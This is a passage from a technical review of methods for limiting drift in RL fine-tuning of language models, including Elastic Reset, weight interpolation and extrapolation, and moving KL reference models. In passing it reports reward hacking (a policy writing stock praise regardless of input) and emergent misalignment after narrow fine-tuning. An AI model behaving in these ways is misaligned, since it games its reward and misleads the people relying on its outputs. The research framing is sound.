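Ramamurthy and colleagues proposed NLPO, a variant of PPO that uses a periodically refreshed copy of the policy to rule out unlikely tokens. With its best settings, NLPO reached a sentiment score of 0.637 at a perplexity of 32.67, which is better than Elastic Reset on both measures. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce NLPO's scores. Their set-up was probably sound, because they got a similar result for ordinary PPO (0.596 and 33.45, against 0.605 and 33.50 in one of the original tables).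 The scores for NLPO and Elastic Reset come from different teams and one set failed to replicate, so they are not a reliable basis for ranking the two methods.

The comparison covers only the low-drift end of the frontier. Before RL, GPT-2 scores 0.489 on sentiment. PPO with no KL limit reached 0.838, at a perplexity of 41.90. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that this policy wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", whatever the review was about. The scores of 0.596 and 0.611 are only about a third of the way from 0.489 to 0.838. In this range, training pushes the policy toward nonsense much less than it does at high drift, where a good anchor would make more difference.

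### A technical assistant with LLaMA-7B

The last experiment is the closest to how companies train assistants. Noukhovitch and colleagues followed StackLLaMA, a recipe from the software company Hugging Face. The recipe fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, trains a reward model on users' upvotes, then runs PPO against that reward model.

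Both arms kept the same KL penalty, so the experiment measures what resets add to a penalty, not whether they can replace one. The reward rose by 0.96 with resets and 0.81 without. Perplexity on the question-and-answer data started at 4.43 and ended at 4.57 with resets and 4.62 without. Measured in average log probability, resets removed about a quarter of that rise.

The result that gets the most attention is on HumanEval, where the policy trained with resets still solved 11.0% of the programming problems on the first try, avoiding the drop seen with PPO alone. If the effect is real, it matters because the reward did not encourage programming skill and the KL penalty had failed to preserve it. But HumanEval has so few problems that, at these success rates, the sampling error on the difference between two models is about 3.2 percentage points, the same size as the gap. Both models attempt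 the same problems, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this estimate suggests. The result is encouraging, but a larger set of problems could easily overturn it.

In the film review and assistant experiments, the drift measurements are more trustworthy than the reward gains, because Noukhovitch and colleagues measured reward with the reward model that the policy was optimising, or with retrained copies of it. Gao and colleagues showed that such a score can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. Retrained copies help a little because they don't share every random quirk of the original, but they do share its training data and architecture, and probably many of its mistakes. Human raters or a separate, much stronger reward model would have given a better measure of quality.

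### How far back does a reset go?

Noukhovitch and colleagues used ρ = 0.995, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/(1−ρ) = 200 updates. After 1,000 updates, the initial weights θ0 make up 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the average. The resets came thousands of steps apart. If each step updated the average, almost nothing of θ0 would remain in it by the time of a reset, and the reset would return the policy only to somewhere close to its weights from slightly earlier in training.

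For film reviews, the number of gradient updates between resets depends on what a step is. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe a run of 64k updates with a reset every 17 epochs. They built on the work of Ramamurthy and colleagues, whose default settings also come to 64,000 steps, but those are not gradient updates. In each round, the policy collects 1,280 steps of new text, then makes five passes over it in batches of 64, which gives 100 gradient updates. A whole run has 50 rounds and 5,000 gradient updates. AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, the software library for these experiments, counts each round as one training iteration. If an epoch means one round, the resets came 1,700 gradient updates apart, after rounds 17 and 34.

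(A step in this library appears to be a single generated token, since its reward functions work token by token. The whole run would then consist of about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens each, which is tiny.)

It remains unclear how often the average was updated within a round, and this greatly affects the method. The table compares three possible update schedules in a toy model where every round moves the policy the same distance in a straight line away from θ0, with ρ = 0.995 and resets after rounds 17 and 34. "Final distance" is in units of one round's movement, so an ordinary 50-round run ends at 50. The last column shows the result without the step that returns the average to θ0.

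| The average updates once per | Updates between resets | Share of θ0 left in the average | Movement undone by the first reset | Final distance | Final distance, average never returned to θ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | 1,700 | 0.02% | 12% | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Pass over the data | 85 | 65% | 81% | 20.3 | 22.4 |
| Round | 17 | 92% | 96% | 16.8 | 17.5 |

These rows describe quite different methods. On the fastest schedule, Elastic Reset barely anchors the policy to θ0, and it ends where an ordinary run would have been after 46 rounds. Its only possible advantage over stopping there is that it averages out noise, and that advantage is small. If the policy also wanders at random, the average carries 82% of the random walk's expected squared distance into the next stretch, compared with 88% for a run that stopped at the same point on the steady path.

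On the slowest schedule, a reset undoes almost all of the policy's training. The final policy has had about 17 rounds of training since then, but its value function has been trained for 34 more. This would fit with quick recovery after a reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues credit to the average. The fair comparison would then be a 17-round run with a well-trained value function, rather than a 50-round run.

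When reimplementing the method, it therefore makes sense to first choose ρⁿ, the weight left on θ0 after n updates of the average. With ρ = 0.995, resetting every 138 updates keeps half the weight on θ0.

### What the ablations separate

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. They compared the full double reset with two partial versions, one that reset the policy to the average but never returned the average to θ0, and one that reset the policy straight to θ0. They also varied the decay rate and set β to zero.

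Resetting the policy directly to θ0 gives the strongest anchor but loses the most learning. In the film-review schedule, the policy would start its last 16 rounds from θ0, and only the value function would retain anything learned in earlier rounds. This variant is closest to what Nikishin and colleagues did, and it suffers most from PPO's lack of a replay buffer.

Skipping the step that returns the average to θ0 makes little difference in the toy model, at most 2.1 rounds' travel out of 50, because the run has only two resets. It could matter much more over a long run. With the return, the policy's position just after each reset settles at a fixed distance from θ0, about 0.8 rounds' travel if the average updates once per round and 4.9 if it updates once per pass. Without it, the policy moves farther from θ0 by the same amount every cycle. On the fastest schedule, even the full method keeps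 moving outward, because the average retains almost nothing of θ0 by the time the policy copies it. So the method limits drift only if the average returns to θ0 and ρⁿ is well above zero.

The decay rate has a strong effect for the same reason. With 1,700 updates of the average between resets, a reset in the toy model undoes 6% of the movement at ρ = 0.99, 12% at ρ = 0.995, and 48% at ρ = 0.999. A decay rate tuned for one run will not carry over to another with a different interval or batch size.

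Setting β to zero removes the penalty and leaves the resets as the only anchor. Each stretch between resets is then an ordinary unpenalised run, like the one that learned to recommend every film to everybody, and how far the policy drifts depends on the length of the stretch. The stretch after the last reset is the riskiest, because it produces the final policy and no later reset corrects it. An engineer could guard against this by ending the run on a reset or deploying the averaged model.

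If the KL penalty stays on, it can also interfere with the resets. AllenAI's library includes a controller that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target. A reset sharply lowers the divergence, so the controller weakens the penalty, and the policy would then move away from the initial model faster than it did before the reset. A fixed β avoids this problem.

### Choosing the interval

Frequent resets erase learning, but damage accumulates when resets are rare. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, measured both effects in a setting that has no reward but where, as in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output.

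In test-time training, a model keeps updating some of its weights during use by learning to predict the text it is processing. This lets it store information that no longer fits in its attention window. Luo and colleagues gave a 125-million-parameter model 8,192 tokens from a book, then had it write 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens each. After each chunk, they took one gradient step on the feed-forward modules in its last three layers. They periodically paused to test it on human-written passages from the same book. The control model generated text in the same way but discarded the updates from that text.

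By the end, the model that kept its updates was 3.01 nats per token worse than the control at predicting human text, a twentyfold increase in perplexity. The damage stayed small at first and then grew. Resetting the adaptable weights to their initial values changed this as follows:

| Policy | Gap to the control at the end (nats per token) | Share of the damage left |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 3.01 | 100% |
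| Reset every 32 chunks | 1.92 | 63.9% |
| Reset every 8 chunks | 0.17 | 5.8% |

Making the reset interval four times as long left eleven times the damage, as one would expect if harm compounds between resets. This favors short intervals, but they also lose some of the benefit of updating. On streams of real text, where updating is useful, keeping every update improved prediction by 0.085 nats. Resetting every eight chunks removed nearly all of the harm but kept 0.0375 nats of that improvement, or 44.1%.

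Resets seem to have helped by interrupting a loop in which worse weights write worse text and the model then trains on that text. When Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write the chunks while the learner kept updating, 98.3% of the damage disappeared. In a matched comparison, the learner in that condition ended further from its initial weights than the damaged model did, so distance alone can't have caused the damage.

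A policy in reinforcement learning has the same loop, except that a reward grades each answer before the policy learns from it. A good reward should break the loop by scoring repetitive rubbish badly, but a reward model that gives it high scores will speed the loop up. The 44% and 5.8% therefore don't predict how much Elastic Reset would keep or remove in a given run, though the shape of the trade-off probably carries over. These resets also went all the way to the initial weights, with no average, so they are closer to the ablation that resets straight to θ0 than to the full method.

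Something similar happens with image classifiers. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) tested methods that continuously adapt a classifier to changing images. Nearly all of them eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Simply resetting to the pre-trained weights at regular intervals matched or beat these methods.

Resetting on a fixed schedule is still crude, because it treats a healthy model and a collapsing one alike. In the runs of Luo and colleagues, learning did hardly any harm on most late passages. The harm exceeded half a nat in only 12 of 72 measurements, all from four of the 24 text streams. They instead test each proposed update on independent human text and keep it only if prediction on that text gets no worse. On streams the model wrote itself, this left a gap of 0.07 nats at 125 million parameters and none at 760 million. On a stream of real text, the test accepted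 89 of 113 updates, so it still allowed useful learning.

Someone running Elastic Reset could borrow the idea by tracking perplexity on a fixed set of human documents and resetting when it rises past a limit. This takes a few forward passes. It would miss losses that don't show up in perplexity, such as those on the programming problems, unless the checks also included a skill benchmark.

### Later work on newer models

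There seems to be no published replication of Elastic Reset on a model newer or larger than LLaMA-7B. Most teams that want a moving anchor have instead used a reference reset, which leaves the policy unchanged and moves the KL penalty's reference model to match it.

The most similar method to Elastic Reset is Rejuvenation, from *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026). It is applied once, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. It first averages the fine-tuned model's weights equally with those of the base model. It then restores the base values of the neurons that contribute most to tokens the model has become over-confident about. On a 4-billion-parameter model, using Rejuvenation before reinforcement learning raised the average benchmark score from 17.0 to 17.6. The average rose from 14.1 to 16.3 on benchmarks unlike the training data, but fell slightly on those similar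 to it. Restoring too many neurons erased useful behaviour.

The gain in the overall average is small, and it comes from a reset at a different stage of training and toward a different anchor, so it is not evidence for Elastic Reset. Selecting which neurons to reset is the more relevant idea, because Elastic Reset multiplies every direction of the update by about the same factor, whether or not that direction affects the model's answers. Resetting only the neurons that cause the damage could in principle keep more of what the policy has learned, provided the method for finding them works during reinforcement learning as well as before it.

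## What is gained and lost by interpolating back to the initial weights?

Interpolation is simpler than Elastic Reset. When training has finished, an engineer computes

θ_α = (1−α)θ0 + αθ

once, weight by weight. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it runs exactly as fast as the trained policy. What it gives up is some of the reward that training earned. How much it gives up seems to depend mainly on how far training had gone.

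### Origins in image classification

The method became well known through Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), who called it WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically taught, by matching each picture to the category names. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it much better on ImageNet but worse on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and photographs that an earlier classifier had mislabelled.

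| CLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on the five related sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The midpoint between the initial and fine-tuned weights did better than either on both measures. To find out why, Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case, fine-tuning only the last layer, where interpolating the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores for each category. The two models made different mistakes, and each was usually more confident on the kind of image it handled better, so the average tended to match the model that was right. This explanation is only a plausible analogy for a network fine-tuned in every layer.

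Language models trained with reinforcement learning are a harder case for interpolation. The trained policy gets higher scores from the reward model, but the initial model is better at tasks such as reading comprehension, so there is less reason to expect a point between them to be best at both.

### Interpolation against its rivals

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the most thorough comparison on language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on chat transcripts to get the initial model, then trained it on a data set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of their experiments use rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler alternative to PPO. In each round, the policy writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the policy learns to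 imitate those answers.

The tests for forgetting covered common-sense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

| Method | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Mixes θ0 and θ after training | α from 0 to 1 |
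| Early stopping | Keeps an earlier checkpoint | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
| Weight penalty (L1 or L2) | Penalises distance from θ0 during training | Five strengths of each |
| LoRA | Limits each layer's update to a product of two thin matrices | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences from the initial model's output probabilities | Three strengths |
| Replay | Mixes pre-training text into the training data | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
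| KL penalty, with PPO | Lowers the reward as the policy diverges from the initial model | β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly every other method. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. That was only about 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens, so the sample probably missed many skills. Lin and colleagues also tried a moving average, which they credit to Noukhovitch and colleagues, and it did worse than interpolation. Their name for it, "stochastic moving averaging", suggests averaging without resets, so it may not be a fair test of Elastic Reset.

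The comparison with the KL penalty matters most here, because most engineers would otherwise use that penalty. Lin and colleagues found interpolation "much more effective" at trading reward against forgetting. But they tested only a fourfold range of β, which covers only part of the KL penalty's frontier, because PPO collapsed at anything below 0.05. The policies would suddenly refuse to answer or stop in mid-sentence. They describe their PPO set-up as unstable, and they ran it with three random seeds and kept the best policies.

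### Why weight penalties lose

Penalizing distance from the initial weights seems like the most natural alternative to interpolation. The L2 version subtracts λ‖θ − θ0‖² from the training objective, which pulls each weight toward its initial value with a force proportional to how far it has moved. This requires storing a copy of θ0 but not running the initial model.

In theory, penalising the squared distance from θ0 during training should beat interpolation. If the reward along some direction is a parabola with curvature h that peaks at a distance d from θ0, then with a penalty of (λ/2)x² on a movement x, the best movement is d·h/(h+λ). For λ = 0.1, the policy moves 91% of the way to the peak in a direction with h = 1, where movement strongly affects the reward, and 9% of the way in a direction with h = 0.01, where it has little effect. Interpolating halfway back from the peak keeps 50%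 of the movement in both directions. In general, a penalised run that reached its optimum would earn the most reward possible at its distance from θ0, because any policy that earned more without being farther away would score higher on the penalised objective.

Yet Lin and colleagues found the penalty inferior to interpolation on OpenLLaMA, and Wortsman and colleagues found that no strength of L2 penalty matched the interpolation curve on CLIP. Distance from θ0 may be a poor measure of lost skills, because weight changes of the same size can affect the outputs very differently depending on their direction. Noise probably matters too, because the final weights of a penalised run still depend on its last noisy steps. The only other method that reached the interpolation curve on CLIP was an exponential moving average of the weights during training, which smooths out random movement.

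The penalised runs on OpenLLaMA were also at a disadvantage because they trained the model to imitate a fixed set of high-scoring answers from an ordinary run. The model did not generate and score its own answers, so it had no opportunity to improve on that set.

Interpolation also has a practical advantage, because its strength can be varied after a single training run, while every penalty strength needs its own run. Wortsman and colleagues found that a training setting can have a large effect that is easy to miss. Lowering the learning rate of a ten-epoch run from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁶ changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed accuracy on related test sets by up to 8 points, which someone tuning on ImageNet alone would not have noticed.

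### A different coefficient for each part of the network

Lin and colleagues then split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and interpolated one block at a time, leaving the other two as trained. Interpolating the first eight layers improved both the reward and scores on the skill benchmarks. They explain this with a simplified classifier, for which averaging two models helps more when their tasks are alike and less when the models already rely on the same features. Early layers mostly represent words and other basic features, which every language task needs. The theory covers only a single layer and two classification tasks, so it is more a motivation for the experiment than an explanation of the result.

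Their improved method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), gives each block its own coefficient. Choosing the coefficients to maximise reward would be another reinforcement learning problem, so they use a shortcut:

1. Have the fully trained policy answer the training prompts, and sample about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
2. Fix the average of the coefficients at a chosen α.
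3. Adjust the individual coefficients by gradient descent so that the merged model gives those answers as much probability as possible.

The fixed average does all the anchoring. Without it, the fit would push every coefficient toward 1, since the fully trained policy wrote the answers. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix makes the coefficients sum to α instead of averaging α, which is probably a slip.)

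HMA had a better frontier than plain interpolation whether the model was trained with rejection sampling, PPO or DPO (which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers). Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, which is consistent with the extra coefficients overfitting the reward.

The only exact scores compare HMA with two unmodified chat models, not with plain interpolation. On Zephyr-7B-β, which Hugging Face trained with DPO, reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a GPT-4 baseline, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. On Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the sampling error on these win rates is about one point. The gains in reading and translation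 are modest, and the gains in win rate could be chance.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces forgetting without hurting reward. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the update, and a model so close to its starting point would probably lose some reward. Perhaps 0.2 was the initial model's share in their experiments, which would be α = 0.8 in the notation used here. Anyone copying this work can easily test both values.

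### Merging at every training step

Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team were less impressed by one-off interpolation. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose merging during training instead. They start from the supervised update vector τ, the difference between the supervised model's weights and those of the pre-trained model it came from. At every step, the optimiser adds a small multiple of τ to its usual update:

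θ ← θ + (1−a)·F(Δθ) + a·F(τ)

In this version, called OnDARE, Δθ is the ordinary gradient-based update, a is a small merging weight, and F keeps a random subset of the entries and sets the rest to zero.

This method pushes the policy further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took, by the same amount at every step, however far the policy has drifted. Despite its name, it doesn't pull the policy back to θ0. The push is also tiny at the setting with the best average skill score, a = 5×10⁻⁷, where 10,000 steps would add at most 0.5% of the supervised update. Larger values of a destabilised training.

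They trained three models with DPO and tested them on 12 skill benchmarks, averaged by category, and on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the difference from ordinary DPO in points.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B skills | Qwen1.5-1.8B AlpacaEval | Qwen1.5-7B skills | Qwen1.5-7B AlpacaEval | LLaMA-3-8B skills | LLaMA-3-8B AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
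| Supervised model, before DPO | 0.0 | −0.80 | −1.1 | −0.95 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
| Retuned KL penalty | +0.4 | +0.02 | +0.1 | +0.08 | +1.0 | −1.02 |
| Moving average | 0.0 | −0.10 | −0.2 | +1.24 | +0.3 | +0.34 |
| One-off interpolation | +0.2 | −0.96 | −0.2 | −1.65 | −1.2 | +0.02 |
| OnDARE | +0.5 | +0.05 | +1.1 | +0.28 | +1.3 | +1.57 |

One-off interpolation did badly. On both Qwen models, it erased DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and scored below the model that DPO started from. On LLaMA-3, it kept the AlpacaEval gain but scored lower on skills than both the starting model and the DPO-trained model. If the pattern is real, it contradicts the WARP paper's assumption that an interpolated policy earns at least the weighted average of the rewards of the two policies it combines.

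Interpolation had hardly any forgetting to undo, though, because on average ordinary DPO left the skills of all three models as good as before or slightly better. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reading and translation clearly declined. When training has not reduced skills overall, moving back toward θ0 can only lose gains.

OnDARE was the only method in the table that improved every column. Most of its gains are under 1.6 points, small enough to come from sampling error, so their consistency across three models is better evidence than the size of any single gain. With IPO, another preference-learning method, OnDARE raised the score on MT-Bench (a chat test graded by GPT-4) from 7.06 to 7.09 but lowered the average skills score from 58.1 to 57.0. It also has to keep τ in memory throughout training.

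Lu and colleagues also tried merging less often, at intervals of 5 to 200 steps. As the interval grew, the MT-Bench score dropped toward that of ordinary training, while the skill average fell less. Frequent merging seems to do more to raise reward than to prevent forgetting.

### Mixing outputs instead of weights

In the ideal case described earlier, blending in a share α of the trained policy's log probabilities imitates a KL penalty of β/α. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turned this into a way of generating text. At each token, they run both models, mix the scores the two models give to every possible next token, and sample from the result:

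softmax( α·h_θ + (1−α)·h_θ0 )

where h_θ and h_θ0 are the two models' scores. This is still an approximation, because the exact blend applies to whole answers and not to one token at a time. But it does not require the scores to change linearly with the weights, as interpolating the weights does. The drawback is that running two models doubles the time and memory needed for every answer.

The approximation works well enough to tune β. Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation policy at β = 0.1, used the blend to approximate policies trained at strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and then trained a separate policy at each of those strengths for comparison. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The blended and retrained policies had similar win rates, and both showed that β = 0.1 had been too strong. But on a measure of whether a policy gives more probability to the summaries people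 preferred, the blended and retrained policies diverged as α rose above 1.

On Zephyr-7B-β, interpolating the weights worked but scored somewhat lower on MT-Bench than blending the outputs. Blending takes twice as much compute to run, while interpolation adds none.

Zephyr also shows how much damage alignment training can do. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems, its average over six standard tests including GSM8K, and its MT-Bench score.

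| Version of Zephyr-7B-β | GSM8K | Average of six tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.5% | 59.8% | not given |
| DPO, β = 0.1 (as released) | 12.7% | 59.2% | 7.37 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0% | 61.6% | 7.23 |

DPO cut the model's maths accuracy by two thirds, but the average benchmark score barely changed because the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 14 points. Interpolating between the initial and DPO weights suggested that α = 0.5 would keep most of the MT-Bench score, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model with double the penalty. Retraining recovered about 73% of the lost maths accuracy and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.14 points. Because this recovery came from retraining rather than interpolation, it shows only that interpolation can find a good setting with little compute.

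A 2025 follow-up, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues), avoids the doubled computation by training a single model to match the blended scores. The paper blends a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with DeepScaleR, a policy trained from that same model with reinforcement learning on maths problems. At α = 0.5, the resulting model solved 38.3% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, compared with 30.0% for the initial model and 37.5% for DeepScaleR. On two other maths tests it scored between the two. So on maths, half of the update worked nearly as well as the full update.

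### Going past the trained weights

The formula also allows α above 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took twelve public chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on human or AI preferences, and moved each one past its trained weights along the line from its supervised starting point. They tried α from 1.1 to 1.5 and chose the best value for each model with a reward model that was not used to train them.

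All twelve models improved, by 0.3 to 4.5 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval and by 0.02 to 0.66 on MT-Bench. A separate average over six skill tests rose slightly overall. Under the local rule, KL divergence from the initial model grows as α², so α = 1.5 would multiply the policy's original divergence by 2.25. At least on these benchmarks, the extra drift did no visible harm.

If a policy improves when its weights are pushed further in the direction training moved them, training stopped short of the best point along that line. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, and to noise in training signals that reach the model only through sampled text. They tested the idea by training one model on different amounts of preference data. The supervised starting point scored 8.7% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval.

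| Preference data used | After training | After extrapolation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |

A model trained on 20% of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it. Extrapolation helped the policies with little training most, which fits the explanation. However, the gain was larger at 20% of the data than at 5%, probably because the direction of the update was inaccurate with too little data.

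Extrapolation also exaggerates the policy's learned errors. People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, and the policy trained on 40% of the data began writing much longer ones after a small extrapolation, with no lasting gain in reward. Raising the learning rate or training for more epochs had the same effect, and reduced what extrapolation could add. The method also failed when the two models were not the start and end of the same preference training. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through its supervised version made answers worse, and combining two models with different pre-trained ancestors could produce a model that did not work at all.

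The output-space version works past α = 1 too. Zhu and colleagues blended outputs at α = 2 and raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 20.2% to 28.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 25.2% to 36.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. (They print identical AlpacaEval scores for this method on two unrelated smaller models, so at least one of those is probably a copying error.)

Some of the loss may show up only in longer conversations. Zhu and colleagues built a lighter version that trains one extra layer and blends the outputs with and without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval rose from 14.2% at α = 0.5 to 31.0% at α = 2, but the second-turn MT-Bench score fell from 7.53 to 5.58. The interpolated model had a better second-turn score than either endpoint.

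A policy that stopped training too early gains from extrapolating past its final weights (α > 1), while one that trained too long gains from interpolating back toward its initial weights (α < 1). Evaluating a policy at α = 0.8 and α = 1.2 with a judge it was not trained on would show which kind it is.

For some policies, preference scores barely change with α. Lin and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Zephyr-7B-β by 1.2 points by moving it toward its initial weights, while Zheng and colleagues raised it by 0.9 points by moving it away from them. Both gains are smaller than the 2.1-point difference between the two teams' scores for the unmodified model (8.1% and 10.2%). Liu and colleagues found that the model's MT-Bench score at α = 1 was close to its peak. For a policy like this, preference scores are little help in choosing α, and the choice should depend on how well it restores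 lost skills such as maths.

### Undoing harm from other fine-tuning

Most recent work on moving weights back instead tries to restore some of the safety training that a finished chat model loses when developers fine-tune it on a specialised task, even with harmless data. The initial model is the safe one in this case, so moving back toward it should recover what was lost.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that simply merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety. The merged model also outperformed the fine-tuned model on the new task, as happened with CLIP. The method needed no extra safety data, which developers outside the original lab rarely have.

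Other methods move back only part of the network. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes copying a small subset of the original weights into the fine-tuned model step by step, and undoing copies that reduce performance on the new task too much. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, using a model given extra safety training instead of the initial one. This requires some safety data, but the same safety-tuned model can be reused for many fine-tuning jobs. Both papers report a better balance of safety and task performance than competing methods.

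Stopping training early may be enough in some cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently. The models usually mastered the task before the bad behaviour appeared, so early stopping avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment, which is useful when developers can't access intermediate checkpoints, as with commercial fine-tuning services. Interpolation would be worth testing against both methods, since anyone with the initial and final weights can do it after training.

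All of these methods rely on the initial model being worth returning to, but when a helpful assistant is trained with human feedback, the initial model is usually less safe than the trained one. Liu and colleagues blended Zephyr with its supervised starting point and asked the resulting models how to make a fake credit card. Blends close to the starting point gave instructions, those with more of the trained policy warned against making one, and those far past the trained policy were incoherent. The KL penalty has the same limitation. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that adding one to supervised fine-tuning pulled models back toward their starting behaviour whether the change had been harmful or beneficial.

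## What happens when the KL penalty's reference model is moved during training?

Elastic Reset and interpolation pull the policy back toward its initial weights. Several recent training recipes instead move the reference model, against which the KL penalty measures divergence. The penalty then no longer ties the policy to its starting point, so the policy can move further from it. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier in the reinforcement learning run.

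In a reference reset, the training code periodically copies the policy's current weights into the reference. With an EMA reference, it blends a small share μ of the policy's weights into the reference at every update. Elastic Reset keeps the same running average, with μ = 1 − ρ, but overwrites the policy with it.

### A limit on speed instead of distance

Suppose the policy moves a distance v in the same direction at every step. Each step widens the gap between the policy and its EMA reference by v, and each reference update closes a fraction μ of it. The gap stops growing at about v/μ, where the two effects cancel, so the reference trails the policy by about 1/μ steps. With μ = 0.01, it is about 100 steps behind, whether the run has lasted 1,000 steps or 100,000.

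By the local rule, KL grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the policy's speed quadruples its KL from the reference. The penalty therefore discourages fast movement but does not limit total distance, because a policy that drifts slowly in one direction incurs the same small penalty for as long as it keeps going.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out these dynamics for small updates, assuming that the reward gradient and the Fisher matrix F change slowly. Their equations imply that the policy's speed in a given direction is its unpenalised speed divided by

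1 + ηβλ/μ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the value of F in that direction. Take the earlier example of two weights with F values of 100 and 0.01, and let ηβ = 0.0001 and μ = 0.01. The penalty halves the speed of the first weight and slows the second by only 0.01%. With a fixed reference, each weight would eventually stop where the pull of the penalty equals the push from the reward. With an EMA reference, neither stops while the reward still pushes.

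The penalty can be too strong. If ηβλ exceeds ρ in the stiffest direction, the gap between policy and reference oscillates, and if ηβλ exceeds 1 + ρ, the gap grows without bound.

### Resets have the same ideal optimum as a weaker penalty

Each round of training between resets has its own exact optimum, given by the formula for the penalised objective with the latest reference in place of π0. If every round reaches its optimum, the policies are

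π₁ ∝ π0 · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π0 · exp(2r/β)

and, after i rounds,

πᵢ ∝ π0 · exp(i·r/β)

The constants that make the probabilities sum to one drop out because they don't depend on the answer. The last line is the optimum for a single fixed penalty of strength β/i, where i is the number of rounds, including the one before the first reset. Extrapolating the log probabilities of the first round's policy to α = i gives the same policy.

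In the example of the gushing and the plain answer, the policy gushes 23% of the time after one round at β = 1. After two rounds it gushes 45% of the time, the same as after one round at β = 0.5, and after ten rounds more than 99.9%. So with enough resets, a run ends up maximising the reward alone, however strong the penalty in each round.

If training reached the optimum before each reset, resets would be equivalent to weakening the penalty. Any further effect must arise because real training stops short of each optimum and the result depends on the path it takes. Experiments on resets therefore need to compare them with a weaker fixed penalty, and preferably also with one that weakens on the same schedule.

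### Moving the reference in preference training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) moves the reference during training in DPO, IPO and KTO, three related methods that learn from a fixed set of human judgements. The modified versions, TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, are named after trust-region optimisation, which improves a function within a limited range at a time. A soft update blends a share μ of the policy into the reference at every step, and a hard update replaces the reference with the policy every τ steps.

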